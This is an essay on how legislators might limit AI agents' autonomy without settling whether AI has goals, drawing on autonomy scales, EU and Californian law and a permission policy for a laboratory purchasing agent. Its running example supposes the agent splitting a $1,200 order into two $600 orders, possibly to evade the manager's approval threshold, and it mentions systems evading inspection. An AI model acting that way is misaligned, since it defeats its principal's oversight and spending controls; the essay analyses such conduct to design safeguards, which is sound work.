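# Writing legal limits on AI autonomy without settling whether AI has goals

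## What limits on AI autonomy restrict, and what the dispute over machine goals is about

Legal limits on AI autonomy restrict what an AI system may do without a person directing or approving each step. A limit may forbid an action, cap its size, or require someone's consent first. Most of these limits concern AI agents, which are AI systems that act in a digital or physical environment, usually over several steps and with tools such as a browser, code or a payment account. Legislators and regulators are drafting them while philosophers and AI researchers still disagree about whether such systems have goals and what it means to have a goal.

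Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of "agent." Among the leading companies, OpenAI emphasizes accomplishing tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic emphasizes a language model directing its own process and use of tools. The survey also distinguishes two properties that people conflate in everyday talk: autonomy, the capacity to operate without outside guidance, and goal-directed behavior, which involves forming, understanding and achieving objectives. If the two are separate, a drafter can restrict autonomy without first measuring anything about goals.

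### A laboratory's purchasing agent

Suppose a university laboratory connects an AI agent to its inventory database, several suppliers' websites and a payment account. The laboratory manager types one instruction, to keep supplies in stock. The agent then checks the inventory, compares prices and places orders, and most weeks the gloves and pipette tips arrive without anybody having to think about them.

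The agent's capability is what it could do if nothing stopped it, including things the manager never intended, such as emptying the account in an afternoon or ordering a restricted chemical. Its autonomy is how far it acts without a person directing or approving each step. The same software has very little autonomy if the manager confirms every order and a great deal if she only reads a monthly statement. The agent's delegated authority is the power to act that the laboratory has given it and can limit or withdraw. Here the laboratory is the principal, the organization on whose behalf the agent acts, and it has delegated the buying of supplies. If the agent buys a $9,000 centrifuge, the purchase shows that it had the capability and that nobody was checking, but the agent has probably exceeded its authority, since a centrifuge would not normally count as a supply.

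A ban on selling software that can make payments restricts capability, while a rule that a person must confirm each order restricts autonomy, which engineers and regulators often grade on a scale. The laboratory's spending limit on the account restricts delegated authority.

One day the usual supplier cancels a delivery of gloves. The agent finds another seller that charges $1,200, but the laboratory requires the manager's approval for any purchase above $1,000. The agent places two orders of $600 each, and the gloves arrive on time. This behavior is goal-directed in the sense that it tends toward an outcome and adjusts to obstacles. That leaves open whether the agent had the goal of keeping gloves in stock, and whether it split the order to avoid needing the manager's approval.

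### Three answers about the agent's goals

Goal realism is the view that some AI systems have goals as real internal states that help cause what they do. On this view, there is a fact in the purchasing agent's internal workings about what it was trying to achieve when it split the order. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) gives the best reason to look for such states in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, which is that knowing which concepts are active inside a system does not reveal what the system will do with them. The concepts "kill" and "humans" may both be active whether a system represents an instruction to kill humans or a prohibition on killing them. Even when a system represents a complete proposition, it may take the proposition to be true, aim to make it true, or only suppose it for the sake of an inference. In the laboratory's case, internal activity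 representing "this order is below $1,000" might be part of a record of the price or of a plan to avoid the manager, and the two call for very different responses.

There is some evidence that internal states of roughly this kind affect what a system does. Chalmers describes an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello, then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When researchers changed the activity representing a black piece on a certain square to represent a white one, the network's moves changed to suit the altered board. This result concerns the network's model of the game and is little evidence of what the network aims at. Chalmers observes that work in this area has paid little attention to attitudes other than belief and knowledge. In *Does ChatGPT Have a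 Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein make a case that language models have real internal representations, but are much more tentative on whether the models' outputs are stable enough to count as promoting goals. Researchers also cannot identify a goal from the mechanism alone, because, as *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues, picking out an internal state as a belief, a desire or an intention takes behavioral evidence as well. For now, the evidence that these systems have real internal representations is stronger than the evidence that they have goals.

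Interpretationism holds that a system has a goal if ascribing that goal to it predicts its behavior well, so there is no need to search for a hidden state. The view owes most to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, the practice of predicting a thing's behavior by treating it as a rational agent. To predict what the purchasing agent will do, one ascribes to it a desire to keep the shelves full and beliefs about stock and prices, works out what it would be rational to do, and checks the prediction against what happens. This correctly predicts that the agent will look for another seller when the first one cancels. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Dennett's claim that anything so predictable "is in the fullest sense of the word a believer". It applies the view to language agents, which pair a language model with a memory of plain sentences about what they have observed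 and what they want. One such agent's behavior tended, over many steps, to bring about a successful Valentine's Day party, and *AI Wellbeing* concludes that language agents do have beliefs and desires.

The view is attractive because people already ascribe goals to one another on the basis of behavior, without inspecting anyone's brain. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) stress in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that an interpretationist can ascribe such attitudes without assuming consciousness or any particular internal machinery. A drawback is that behavior often fits more than one ascription. Two orders of $600 fit an agent that avoids approval and one that prefers small boxes equally well, and only further cases could separate them. Chalmers also notes that programs which interpret people from behavior alone, including Dennett's, have gradually lost favor among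 philosophers to programs that also use facts about internal mechanisms.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, treats language models as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-desire if one can interpret its behavior as showing that desire, whether or not the desire is genuine. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, points out that this definition matches the interpretationist's word for word. The only difference is that Chalmers stipulates the definition, while the interpretationist offers it as a theory of what belief and desire are. Statutes also routinely stipulate the meanings of ordinary words.

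Goal deflationism is the view that talk of an AI system's goals is at most a convenient description of its behavior. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, defend a version they call goal reductionism. They hold that a trained system acquires a collection of habits that different contexts trigger, and people may or may not choose to summarize these habits as a goal. They contrast this with goal realism. Their definition of goal realism is stricter than the one above, since it requires goals to be explanatorily fundamental. They argue against the picture of a mind with a "goal slot", whose contents one could swap while the rest of the machinery carried on and served the new goal.

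Belrose and Pope argue that training a whole network for a task generally works better than assembling it from reusable parts, so training is unlikely to produce a separate slot for a goal. They also imagine a hospital planner that asks a language model for many possible operation plans, scores each with a classifier that estimates the risk of a malpractice suit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. This system has an explicit inner objective. If it searched through ever more plans, they expect it would pick ones that exploit quirks of the classifier, such as telling staff to clean the operating room forever and never operate, rather than mount a cunning campaign against lawsuits. The inner objective would be a poor guide to what the whole system does. They also borrow a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor about whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black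 dots. Fodor thought there had to be an answer, and attacked the theory of natural selection because selection could not supply one. Belrose and Pope conclude instead that goals with contents that precise do not exist in the physical world.

How strongly these arguments count against goal realism depends on what the realist claims. The efficiency argument weakens the case for a separate goal slot, but a goal could still cause behavior while being spread through a network and mixed with everything else in it. The hospital example counts against inferring a system's aims from one component, but the inner objective it describes does affect which plan the system produces. Belrose has since explained that the section on goal realism was a fallback. The essay's main argument, against one reason for expecting AI systems to scheme against their makers, does not depend on it.

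*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) makes a stronger denial, holding that language models cannot plausibly have the right kinds of intentions for their outputs to mean anything. On the other side, *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) examines two common ways of debunking talk of minds in language models and finds neither decisive. One is to point out that the humanlike behavior breaks down when conditions change. The other is to explain the behavior by its causal history, without appealing to mental states.

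Belrose and Pope count Dennett among the reductionists, while *AI Wellbeing* relies on him to argue that language agents really have desires. Both can cite him because interpretationists and deflationists may agree about every prediction and differ only on whether a goal attribution that predicts well is therefore true or just useful. Realists disagree with both camps more substantively, because they think that examining an agent's internals might reveal a goal that its behavior has not yet shown.

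All parties can accept, meanwhile, that the agent placed two orders of $600 and that nobody approved either.

### Why "goal" is an awkward word for a statute

A company has to know before it releases a product whether a rule covers it, and a court has to decide the same thing later from whatever records survive. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, explains what this requires of a legal definition. Some of the requirements have constitutional weight. The European Union's principle of legal certainty requires that people be able to know exactly what their obligations are, and the American vagueness doctrine invalidates a statute if people of ordinary intelligence must guess at its meaning. A definition should also cover the cases that need regulation and leave out those that do not. Schuett also recommends, as good practice, that people be able to apply the definition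 easily, using information they normally have, and that it still work as technology changes.

If a statute covered "any AI system with the goal of acquiring resources", the firm that sold the laboratory its agent could not tell from its own records whether the statute applied. At trial, a realist, an interpretationist and a deflationist could each testify in good faith and give the court incompatible accounts of what to look for.

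In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, the legal scholar Matthew Scherer (2016) considered how a regulator might define artificial intelligence and found that the most widely used definitions described machines that work to achieve goals. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", had defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. Scherer objected that this replaces one hard-to-define term with another. In common speech a goal is an intention, and whether a machine can have intentions is, he wrote, "more a metaphysical question than a legal or scientific one". A drafter could define "goal" without reference to intention, as any end that someone can state specifically. But then even a simple stamping machine would have the goal of stamping, and the statute would cover much ordinary machinery.

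Chalmers reaches nearly the same conclusion. He accepts that a thermostat aims at a temperature of 70 degrees, because he wants a notion of goal broad enough to help researchers explain any system. A statute that used this notion would be too broad, because it would apply even to thermostats.

Scherer himself says that his alternative, "acting rationally," is no better. It covers harmless chess programs but excludes erratic systems that may be dangerous because nobody can predict them.

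Scherer's argument is limited to defining AI as a whole. A drafter who wanted to single out a small class of dangerous agents could combine "goal" with other conditions, or use the formal measures of goal-directedness that some researchers have proposed. Courts also routinely find intent in human defendants, mostly by inferring it from conduct. Scherer shows only that the word "goal" works badly on its own. His treatment of "autonomous" may be more useful to later drafters. He uses it for machines that act independently of direct human instruction on information they acquire and analyze themselves, and adds in a footnote that the word implies no consciousness or self-awareness. This is close to what may be called a behavioral definition, a legal definition that identifies what it covers by observable abilities, actions or granted authority, without reference to inner states.

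### Regulating designs, uses, capabilities or conduct

Schuett proposes that policymakers stop trying to define AI and start from the risk they want to reduce. They can then describe the source of that risk by how a system is made (such as by reinforcement learning), what people use it for (such as facial recognition by the police) or what it can do. One of his examples of the last kind, which is close to the laboratory's case, compares a virtual assistant that reminds its user of friends' birthdays with one that can buy products. He notes that the second may call for some consumer protection, and the comparison does not depend on whether either assistant has goals.

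Schuett also lists automated decision-making as a capability, which European data protection authorities define as the ability to decide by technological means without human involvement. But whether a human is involved depends on how the laboratory sets up the system. The same purchasing agent meets the definition only if the manager doesn't confirm its orders. Automated decision-making is therefore at least as much a matter of autonomy as of capability, and a drafter who confuses the two may regulate the software when the problem is how it is set up.

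Schuett rates definitions by capability as precise, understandable, practicable and flexible, but finds that they still cover too much and too little. An industrial robot and a vending machine can both manipulate physical objects, but hardly anyone would put them under the same rules. He therefore recommends combining elements so that each narrows the definition. A laboratory rule might apply when a system that can make payments is used to buy hazardous chemicals and no person approves the order. He doesn't use goals in these definitions, but for hypothetical future systems that match the full range of human abilities, he suggests that policymakers might distinguish among types of system, including "non-goal-directed" ones.

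Casey and Lemley (2020), in *You Might Be a Robot*, are more skeptical of definitions. They doubt that a right definition of "robot" or "AI" exists, and they point to the damage that wrong ones do. California defined "bot" so broadly in a law on social media accounts that an ordinary smartphone might qualify, and federal vehicle safety standards presumed that only humans drive. Their main advice is that laws should, where possible, regulate behavior rather than things ("regulate verbs, not nouns"). A rule against buying a certain solvent without a license would bind the laboratory whether the manager, a student or the agent placed the order. Where the law must distinguish robots from other entities, they want courts to do it case by case, using six functional criteria. If fixed definitions are necessary, they want regulators to write them and keep them short-lived.

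This advice is sound for many rules, but it is hard to apply to limits on autonomy. A rule that singles out purchases no person approved must specify what counts as a person's approval and which software it covers, so it still has to define some terms. Case-by-case judgment also gives little guidance to a company that must decide this month whether to release a product. Schuett, who comes from a civil law country, attributes part of this disagreement to legal tradition. He says lawyers with his training prefer definitions in statutes, while common law scholars are more used to definitions that courts develop.

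### Writing, applying and justifying a rule

These proposals make it plausible that a legislature can limit what AI agents do without taking a side on whether AI has goals. The rest of this report examines whether someone can write such a rule, apply it, and justify it while that dispute stays open. A rule may pass one of these tests and fail another.

A rule could bar AI agents from making purchases above $1,000 without a person's prior approval. Lawmakers could write this rule without settling whether AI has goals, because its wording doesn't mention goals or intentions.

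Applying the rule is harder, because the two $600 orders for gloves could count as one purchase or two. If the rule adds that all orders to one seller within a week count as a single purchase, an auditor can settle the matter from the payment log. If it forbids splitting an order "for the purpose of avoiding approval", somebody must determine the agent's purpose, which reopens the dispute among the three positions unless the court looks only to the purposes of the people who built or ran the agent.

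Justifying the rule means giving reasons for having it and for setting the limit at $1,000. A legislator who thinks of agents as fast and sometimes careless clerks can set the limit by asking how large a mistake a laboratory could absorb. A legislator who thinks some agents have goals and will work around whatever stands in their way has reason to distrust any fixed threshold, and may also want inspectors to examine the system's internals. Chalmers would give the second legislator some support, since he thinks knowing a system's goals is crucial to safety, though he grants that a sophisticated system might evade the inspection. The AI researcher who writes as TurnTrout worries, by contrast, that some of the policies advocates were urging in Washington seemed to rest on unsound arguments about AI risk. Both legislators could vote for the same definition of an AI agent and still disagree about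 whether $1,000 is far too strict or far too lax.

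## Limits set by level of autonomy

The same purchasing software can have very little autonomy or a great deal, so a legislature can grade systems by how independently they act and attach heavier duties to the higher grades. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue that this keeps oversight proportionate. Periodic review may be enough for a system that automates a single task under someone's direct oversight, while one that mostly works alone may need continuous monitoring and a way to override it. Without grades, they argue, regulators would hold very different systems to one standard and either burden the harmless ones or overlook the dangerous ones.

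Such grades also require no ruling on machine goals, because who confirmed an order, and who could have stopped it, are matters of record.

### From undersea vehicles to cars

The engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up the best-known early scale, which has ten levels, in a 1978 study of remotely operated undersea vehicles. At level one, a person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out. At level ten, the computer decides whether to do the job and whether to tell anyone about it. Anyone drafting an approval requirement still has to choose between levels five and six. At level five, the computer acts only if the person approves, and at level six, it informs the person in time to stop it. If the person doesn't respond, the computer can't act at level five but can at level six.

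The autonomy scale that lawmakers know best is for driving. SAE International, an engineering standards body, first issued it in January 2014, after its task force studied a German government institute's levels from a 2013 report on the legal consequences of vehicle automation. In SAE's *J3016* (2021), the driver does everything at Level 0. A Level 1 feature handles either steering or speed, and a Level 2 feature handles both while the driver watches the road. From Level 3 upward, the system does all of the driving while it is engaged. A Level 3 system may still need a person to take over, but a Level 4 system can bring the car to a safe stop by itself when something goes wrong. Level 4 systems work only under set conditions, such as on certain roads, while a Level 5 system works wherever a typical driver could drive.

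SAE International avoids the word "autonomous" when describing driving automation, partly because autonomy in law means self-government, and even the most advanced driving systems obey their users' commands. Its levels describe how a person and a machine divide the driving, which is all that a legal limit based on them needs.

### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, apply the idea to AI agents. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and name each level after the user's role. Their example is an agent that researches the economic impact of generative AI, with the same model, tools and computer at all five levels. The laboratory's agent can be described at each level in the same way.

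At Level 1 the user is an operator and keeps full control of the work. She plans it, and the agent helps when she calls on it. The agent may suggest an action, but it doesn't act until she agrees. The laboratory manager would check the shelves and decide what to buy, and the agent might compare glove prices once she had opened a supplier's website.

At Level 2 the manager is a collaborator. She and the agent both plan and carry out tasks, and she can rewrite its plan or take over its work at any moment. She might order the chemicals herself and leave gloves and pipette tips to the agent. If the agent kept going back and forth between two suppliers without ordering anything, she could step in and finish the order.

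At Level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent leads the work over longer stretches and asks her for preferences and expert knowledge. She can pause it, comment and ask for changes, but she may not be able to take over or edit its work directly. The purchasing agent would draft a plan for the month and ask her whether a cheaper brand of glove would be acceptable.

At Level 4 she is an approver, and the agent consults her only when it gets stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires her signature. She can list those actions in advance. The laboratory's agent, with its $1,000 threshold, operates at this level. The manager can veto any order that reaches her, but the two $600 orders never reached her because each was under the threshold. Feng and colleagues identify open problems at this level, including that an agent may not reliably recognize which actions are consequential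 enough to need approval, and that a bored approver may start signing everything.

At Level 5 the user is an observer. She can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, but cannot otherwise influence the agent. If the laboratory dropped the $1,000 rule and left the manager with only a monthly statement and a switch, its agent would move up to this level. Feng and colleagues suspect that the risks of such agents outweigh the benefits in most cases. They allow for exceptions, such as when the agent is confined to a simulation or the task is so complex that a user's help would make the result worse.

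Feng and colleagues let the "user" in these levels be another AI agent. If the laboratory's inventory software both requested the gloves and approved the orders, the purchasing agent would still be at Level 4, although no person had seen the orders. A statute that borrowed these levels to keep people in control would have to require a natural person, as California's vehicle rules do.

### A level that the developer chooses

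Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, which a developer can make separately from decisions about capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before each step, or let an agent whose only tool is a calculator run unattended all day. If they are right, a legislature can require an approval step without requiring a weaker model or finding out what the model aims at. Their definition of agency, which they distinguish from autonomy, uses the word "intention", but their levels of autonomy don't rely on that word. In a footnote, they explain that they mean only an impetus for action, since some people deny that artificial agents can form true intentions.

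The separation has limits, as one of the paper's own examples shows. Some AI companies' safety policies treat the ability to complete certain tasks alone, such as earning money, as a sign of danger. A Level 5 agent might meet that threshold when a Level 4 agent would not. But if the Level 4 agent needs only a simple approval from its user to start earning, the two are about equally risky. A law that put heavy duties on Level 5 and none on Level 4 would mainly encourage companies to add a simple approval step.

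Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates to make levels enforceable. A developer would give an outside body, such as a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, a working copy of its agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the agent operates at a stated level and no higher. The outside body would run its own private tests and, if the agent passed, issue a digital certificate stating the highest level at which the agent may operate. The certificate would cover only a particular model with a particular set of prompts and tools, in a particular environment. Other developers and other agents could read it before dealing with the agent. If the laboratory's supplier gave the agent a new tool for ordering chemicals, the supplier would have to apply for renewal, though renewal might be faster for a minor change.

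The proposed test for assigning a level is less convincing than the certificate itself. In an "assisted evaluation", an agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help, and if it scores above a chosen threshold it counts as Level 5. If it fails, a helper gives approvals, then advice, then closer assistance until the agent reaches the threshold, and the amount of help it needed determines its level. This measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, but a regulator wants to know how much it will do without asking. An agent that ordered the wrong gloves every week and never consulted anybody would fail the unaided round and be assigned a low level of autonomy, even though the laboratory would complain that it was far too independent. A better test would check whether the agent ever takes a listed action without approval. If a separate program blocks unapproved payments, the examiner could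 inspect that program too.

### What an autonomy level leaves out

A highly autonomous system is not necessarily a high-risk one. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have driven themselves at Level 4 for decades, as SAE International points out, while a Level 3 system that can handle mixed traffic in bad weather is much harder to build. SAE International also warns that its level numbers don't rank systems by merit or sophistication. An agent that reorders gloves unattended, from an account that never holds more than $50, is probably less risky than one that can buy hazardous chemicals once a tired manager clicks "approve".

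Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore make autonomy one of four dimensions in what they call an agentic profile, each graded from 0 to 5. Their autonomy scale adapts the SAE levels. Efficacy combines how much an agent can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter to people, so that complete control over a simulation gets the same grade as a limited influence on the physical world. Generality is the range of tasks an agent can handle. Goal complexity rises with the number of subgoals an agent has to put in order and balance against one another. They graded four systems:

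| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, as a plain chatbot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

A statute that set limits by autonomy alone would treat AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet alike, because they have the same autonomy grade. Yet AlphaGo can only place stones on a simulated board, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet could operate a computer.

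The efficacy grades need more work before a legislature could use them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish simulated environments, physical ones, and "mediated" ones, in which an AI system affects the outside world only through people. An agent that pays a supplier fits none of the three very well, because it moves real money without going through a person or handling a physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the grid as a starting point and expect others to refine it.

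Most of the "goal complexity" scale avoids the dispute over whether AI systems have goals. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel state that their account requires no humanlike mental states, and grades 1 to 4 describe the structure of a job: a single aim pursued directly, a single aim needing a longer series of steps, an aim that breaks down into subgoals, and an aim with many competing subgoals. They suggest a rough measure of goal complexity, the length of the tasks a system can complete compared with the effort the same tasks take people. A deflationist can accept all of this by taking "goal" to mean an assigned job. AlphaGo's grade supports that reading. It has the clearest objective of the four systems, to win at Go, but the lowest grade, so the scale evidently doesn't rank how firmly a system holds a goal.

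Grade 5 is different because it refers to the agent's own goals. An agent at this grade can interpret vague objectives and "generate its own goal structures in an unbounded way". The first ability is observable, and the purchasing agent already has some of it, since it has to work out what keeping supplies in stock requires. To test for the second, an examiner would have to distinguish a goal the system came up with from a step toward a goal someone gave it. A realist might look for the answer in the system's internals, while a deflationist would doubt that there is an answer. A legislature could avoid this dispute by ending the scale at grade 4 and calling the dimension "task complexity".

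### Autonomy in European and Californian law

Lawmakers have already made autonomy a reason for imposing duties. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can designate a general-purpose AI model, the kind that underlies most agents, as one with systemic risk, and the model's provider must then assess and manage that risk. The Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, the computation used to train it, its "level of autonomy and scalability" and the tools it can access. The Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for a designation.

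The annex sets no level of autonomy at which duties begin. The Commission weighs autonomy with other factors in an overall assessment. The annex does set a threshold for a model's reach, which it presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access. It also lists autonomy under "benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities", which fits poorly with Feng and colleagues' distinction between autonomy and capability. The company that builds an agent around a model decides later whether a manager must confirm the agent's orders. At this stage, the Commission can presumably examine only how well the model would work if people left it alone, which is a capability. The Act's general definition of an AI system, in Article 3(1), also mentions "varying levels of autonomy" but doesn't grade them.

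California's duties vary more sharply with the level of autonomy. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues one permit for testing autonomous vehicles with a test driver in the seat and another for testing them without one. The DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires manufacturers to submit a safety case, and those that want to test without a driver must also describe the conditions in which the vehicle can operate and how remote staff support it. These rules apply only to vehicles at SAE Levels 3 to 5, so a company whose car is at Level 2 needs no such permit. Whether a company needs one therefore depends on who decides the car's level and by what standard.

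### Uber's supervised test cars

In December 2016 Uber began running self-driving cars in San Francisco without a testing permit. The DMV told the company the same day to "cease the operations" until it had one, according to Reuters' *California Tells Uber to Halt Its Fleet of Self-Driving Cars* (2016). The regulations defined an autonomous vehicle as one with technology that can drive "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator". In *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco*, Levandowski argued that Uber's cars could not do this because a trained operator had to monitor them at all times. He compared them to Teslas with Autopilot, which drivers were using all over the Bay Area without a permit, and complained that the DMV had not explained how Uber's technology differed.

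A week after the launch, the DMV revoked the cars' registrations and Uber suspended the test (Kokalitcheva, *Uber Suspends Its Self-Driving Car Test in San Francisco*, 2016). The following March, the company said it would apply for permits after all (Reuters, *Uber Wants a Permit to Restart Its Self-Driving Car Pilot in California*, 2017).

Uber's reading had some support in the text, since a prototype that needs constant monitoring is, in one ordinary sense, not capable of driving without it. But that reading would exempt almost every prototype from a permit rule written for testing prototypes, and the companies with the least reliable cars would have the strongest claim to exemption.

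Under SAE International's J3016, the manufacturer assigns a car's level according to the design it intends to put into production. J3016 states that it is incorrect to classify a Level 4 design as Level 2 just because a test driver has to supervise it on the road. This gives Levandowski the explanation he asked for, since two cars may need equally close supervision today even though only one of them may be an early version of a car that will need none.

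California has moved in the same direction. A September draft from the California DMV (2016), written before the dispute with Uber, had already tied its definition to SAE Levels 3 to 5. Under the California DMV's later *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a vehicle could count as an autonomous test vehicle even if it needed continuous human supervision. Under the current rules, a test vehicle's status does not depend on whether a person is monitoring it. A marked-up draft from the California DMV (2026) also replaces "capable of operation" at Levels 3 to 5 with "capable or designed with the goal of operating" at those levels. The "goal" here is the designers', and a court can look for it in engineering plans and company emails.

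Relying on design intent has drawbacks. The manufacturer assigns the level, and SAE International concedes that nobody can specify a complete set of tests to verify it, so a company might understate what it is building. California therefore lets the DMV use any relevant information to determine the level, including demonstrations by the manufacturer, other agencies' reports and news coverage. A level also describes only the role a person is supposed to play. Under J3016, a Level 3 feature remains at Level 3 even if the person who should be ready to take over is asleep. Similarly, the laboratory's agent would stay at Feng and colleagues' Level 4 if the manager approved every order without reading it, and whether approvers restrain agents in practice is a separate, empirical question.

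Whoever deploys an agent can easily change its level of autonomy, which is mostly not true of cars. The company that makes the purchasing agent may intend a person to confirm every order, but the laboratory may switch that setting off soon after it starts using the agent. A law based only on the maker's intent would not account for this change, so it would need to put a duty on the deployer as well. Agents should be easier to grade than cars, though, because a log of approvals and a list of settings show fairly directly what an agent may do without approval, while judging whether a car can cope without its driver takes a lot of testing.

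### The objection that autonomy has no levels

*Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026), which surveys how regulators define agentic AI, calls levels of autonomy a fallacy. A language model by itself produces text. It becomes an agent when a developer places it in a loop, where a program reads the model's text as a command, carries it out with an outside tool, feeds the result back to the model and repeats this until the task ends. The paper regards the step from a single answer to a running loop as a difference in kind. It argues that a scale of autonomy puts a chatbot and an agent with access to live services on the same spectrum, separated only by how closely a person is watching. On this account, the scale leads regulators to focus on the lack of human supervision when they should be checking which tools the developer connected and what restrictions apply to the loop.

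They also warn that if regulators reserve the term "agentic AI" for the top two levels of a scale, systems one level down will avoid the rules, even though those systems may already have the loop and the tools that create the risk. Uber tried to use the same kind of gap.

Osmond and Jego are right that the loop matters, and a statute should mention tools. But the loop determines whether a system is an agent, not how independently it acts. The purchasing agent runs in the same loop whether the manager confirms all of its orders, only the large ones or none. Osmond and Jego themselves describe autonomy as "the absence of a human confirmation step" between the model's output and the action. A developer can require that step for some actions and not others, so autonomy is still a matter of degree. Osmond and Jego's proposed definition of agentic AI also involves a degree, since it refers to "minimal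 human intervention".

A scheme of levels can also divide autonomy into separate categories. SAE International does this, rejecting fractions such as 2.5, and it assigns levels to features, so a single car may have a Level 1 cruise control and a Level 4 parking system. A statute on agents could similarly assign levels to kinds of action. It could impose duties wherever a model runs in a loop with access to tools, which would close the gap that worries Osmond and Jego, and increase those duties according to which actions the agent may take without prior confirmation. The law would then cover the laboratory's agent however often it consulted the manager, and the laboratory would take on heavier duties if it raised her approval threshold from $1,000 to $10,000.

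## Limits set by permissions and delegated authority

The laboratory's $1,000 threshold is one term in a grant of authority, along with any decisions the manager has made about sellers, goods and accounts. A legislature could base a whole law on such terms by requiring anyone who deploys an AI agent to record what the agent may do and to block everything else, regardless of why the agent attempts it.

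Employers already limit people in this way. A bank clerk who may approve loans of up to $20,000 cannot approve one for $25,000, whether she is generous, careless or taking bribes. Her motives may matter later, when the bank decides whether to call the police. An AI agent's motives are much harder to establish than a clerk's, so a limit that doesn't depend on knowing them is more useful.

Authority also begins with a decision that a person can write down. A realist, an interpretationist and a deflationist can all compare the same written grant with the same payment log. Because a separate program can enforce the grant, the limit can hold even when the model misinterprets its instructions or acts against them.

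### Writing a permission scope

A permission scope is the list of resources, actions and limits within which an agent may act. The guiding principle is least privilege, a computer security practice in which engineers give each program only the access its task requires. According to *Hong Kong's new guidance on protecting personal data privacy*, by the law firm Reed Smith, Hong Kong and mainland China both now expect organizations to apply this principle to AI agents.

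Defining the scope starts with giving the agent its own account and key. If it logs in with the manager's password, nobody can tell afterwards which orders were hers, and nobody can shut out the agent without shutting her out too. The scope then lists the resources the agent can reach, such as the inventory database and a particular payment account, and the actions it can take with each. Reading and editing inventory records are separate permissions, since an agent that could edit the records could make the shelves look empty and so justify an order.

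Permissions can also limit spending and time. A cap on each purchase limits the loss from a single mistake, and a monthly cap limits the total loss from repeated ones. If the agent's powers have an expiry date, someone has to decide again whether it still needs them.

The system must also log what the agent attempts, including attempts the system refuses, and store the log where the agent cannot alter it. Finally, someone must be able to revoke the grant by disabling the agent's key, because an agent may ignore a message telling it to stop. 虎嗅网's *正在形成的一套agent行动许可系统* (2026), a commentary on Chinese practice, describes such grants as data that software can check, with entries for the principal, the budget, the expiry date and how far the agent may delegate its powers.

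A full policy for the laboratory's agent might read as follows. A separate program, the payment gateway, checks every order before any money moves.

1. Identity. The agent acts for the laboratory through its own account, with its own key. The manager and her deputy speak for the laboratory.
2. Resources. The agent may read the inventory database and the catalogs of five approved sellers. It may charge the supplies account and no other.
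3. Actions. The agent may compare prices and order items on the supplies list, for delivery to the laboratory's address. It may not order chemicals or equipment, add sellers, or edit the inventory, the supplies list or this policy.
4. Limit per purchase. The agent may spend up to $1,000 on a purchase. All orders to one seller within seven days count as one purchase. Above $1,000, the manager or her deputy must approve the order first.
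5. Monthly limit. The agent may spend no more than $4,000 in a calendar month, including on orders the manager has approved.
6. Instructions. The agent takes instructions only from the manager and her deputy, through the purchasing system. It treats all other text, including emails, web pages and messages from other agents, as information.
7. Delegation. The agent may ask other software to compare prices. It may not pass on its key or its power to pay.
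8. Log. The gateway records every order the agent attempts, with the time, item, seller, price and result. The agent cannot edit the log.
9. Expiry and revocation. The policy lapses on June 30. Until then, the manager, her deputy or the finance office may disable the key at any time, and the gateway then cancels any order it has not yet paid for.
10. Default. The gateway refuses any order that this policy does not permit.

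Suppose the usual glove delivery doesn't arrive in March, when the agent has spent $1,840 that month. Another approved seller, from which the agent has bought nothing recently, charges $1,200 for the gloves the laboratory needs. The agent orders half of them for $600. The gateway confirms the key, finds the seller and the gloves on their respective lists, and checks the address. The order brings the seven-day total with this seller to $600 and the monthly total to $2,440, so the gateway allows it.

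A minute later the agent orders the other half. This would bring the seven-day total to $1,200, so the gateway refuses the order under clause 4, logs it and refers it to the manager. It would do the same whether the agent split the purchase to avoid her approval or because it preferred smaller deliveries.

The gateway would also have refused the second order if it had been for pipette tips that the laboratory had run out of that day, so the rule will sometimes be a nuisance. The rule also leaves a gap, because the agent could buy half the gloves from each of two approved sellers and both orders would pass. A legislator who thinks agents work around obstacles will expect this. The monthly limit would then protect the laboratory, because the agent's orders cannot total more than $4,000 however it divides them.

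### Hard limits on trading algorithms

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted limits of this kind in November 2010, long before anyone connected a language model to a payment account. Some trading firms had been sending orders to exchanges under their brokers' identification codes without the brokers checking the orders first. The SEC ended this practice with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule.

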